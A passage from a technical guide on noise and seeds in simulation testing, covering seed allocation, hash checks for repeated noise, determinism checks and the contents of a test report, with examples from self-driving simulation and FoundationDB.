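k = √(rW/B)

With r = 20 in this example, the tester should use about five seeds per scenario. For the same total resources, this gives a variance about 31% lower than one seed per scenario.

A tester who runs every scenario only once, with one seed each, also can't tell whether failures depend on the scenario or on the noise. Running a few hundred scenarios twice with independent noise is enough to estimate roughly how much each contributes. The covariance between the first and second results estimates B, the variance due to the scenario, and subtracting it from the total variance gives W, the variance due to noise.

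The formula assumes that every run has independent noise, so it doesn't apply if scenarios share a noise sequence.

To find out whether a particular scenario is safe, testers need to run it with many seeds. If it fails with 5% of noise sequences, the chance of seeing at least one failure with k seeds is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 seeds and 95% for 59. A team with 1,000 runs might therefore use 59 seeds for each of ten critical scenarios, such as a child running into the road, and spend the other 410 runs on new scenarios with one seed each. It should estimate the average failure rate from those 410 runs alone, since it chose the critical scenarios because they are dangerous.

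### Checking and reporting the noise

A tester can check the noise by saving a hash of the values each source produces in each run. The hashes should match when two runs have the same seed and settings, and differ when the seeds differ. Jankowski's automated tests compare the agents' observations in both ways. They also run two simulations alternately in one program to check that neither affects the other.

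The tester should hash each noise source separately and compare the hashes between runs. If the wind changes from run to run but the lidar repeats the same dropouts, a single hash of all the noise will differ every time and the tester will miss the repetition. Separate hashes also help detect when a saved seed no longer reproduces the same noise. On the chip forum, jeremy.ralph suggested printing one random number at the end of each run and comparing it with the previous run's. Another engineer replied that every process has its own generator, so the number could stay the same even if the noise elsewhere had changed.

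Hashes detect only exact repetition, so they would miss the shifted sequences from seeds 7 and 6 of the toy generator and the correlation between seeds 1 and 2 in CARLA. The tester should also plot or correlate some of the noise values.

Repeating some runs tests whether the simulator is deterministic. FoundationDB's developers repeated about 1% of their simulations with identical inputs, according to notes on a 2014 talk, *testing distributed systems w deterministic simulation 2014*. At that rate, a team running 20,000 simulations a night would make 200 comparisons. If one repeat in 1,000 diverges from the original, the team has an 18% chance of noticing on the first night and an 86% chance within ten nights. S2's engineers compare detailed logs from two runs with the same seed in every automated build. Making some of these comparisons on different computers is also useful, since S2's early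 failures often could not be reproduced on another type of machine.

Anyone reading a test report needs enough information to judge how varied the noise was and to repeat a failure. The report should state:

- how many scenarios the team ran, and how many different noise sequences each one received;
- how the team chose the seeds, which noise sources they control, and which sources stay fixed or vary outside the team's control;
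- the versions of the system and the simulator, the hardware and all settings;
- the seed and the recorded noise for every failure;
- which seeds the developers used to improve the system, which they held out, and how often they have looked at the held-out results;
- how many runs the team repeated, how many of those diverged, and which tests it discarded.

Marionette's notes call for failure reports to print the full configuration, not just the seed. A simulated network fault depends on both the random number and the probability the team has set, so the same seed can drop a message in one configuration and deliver it in another.
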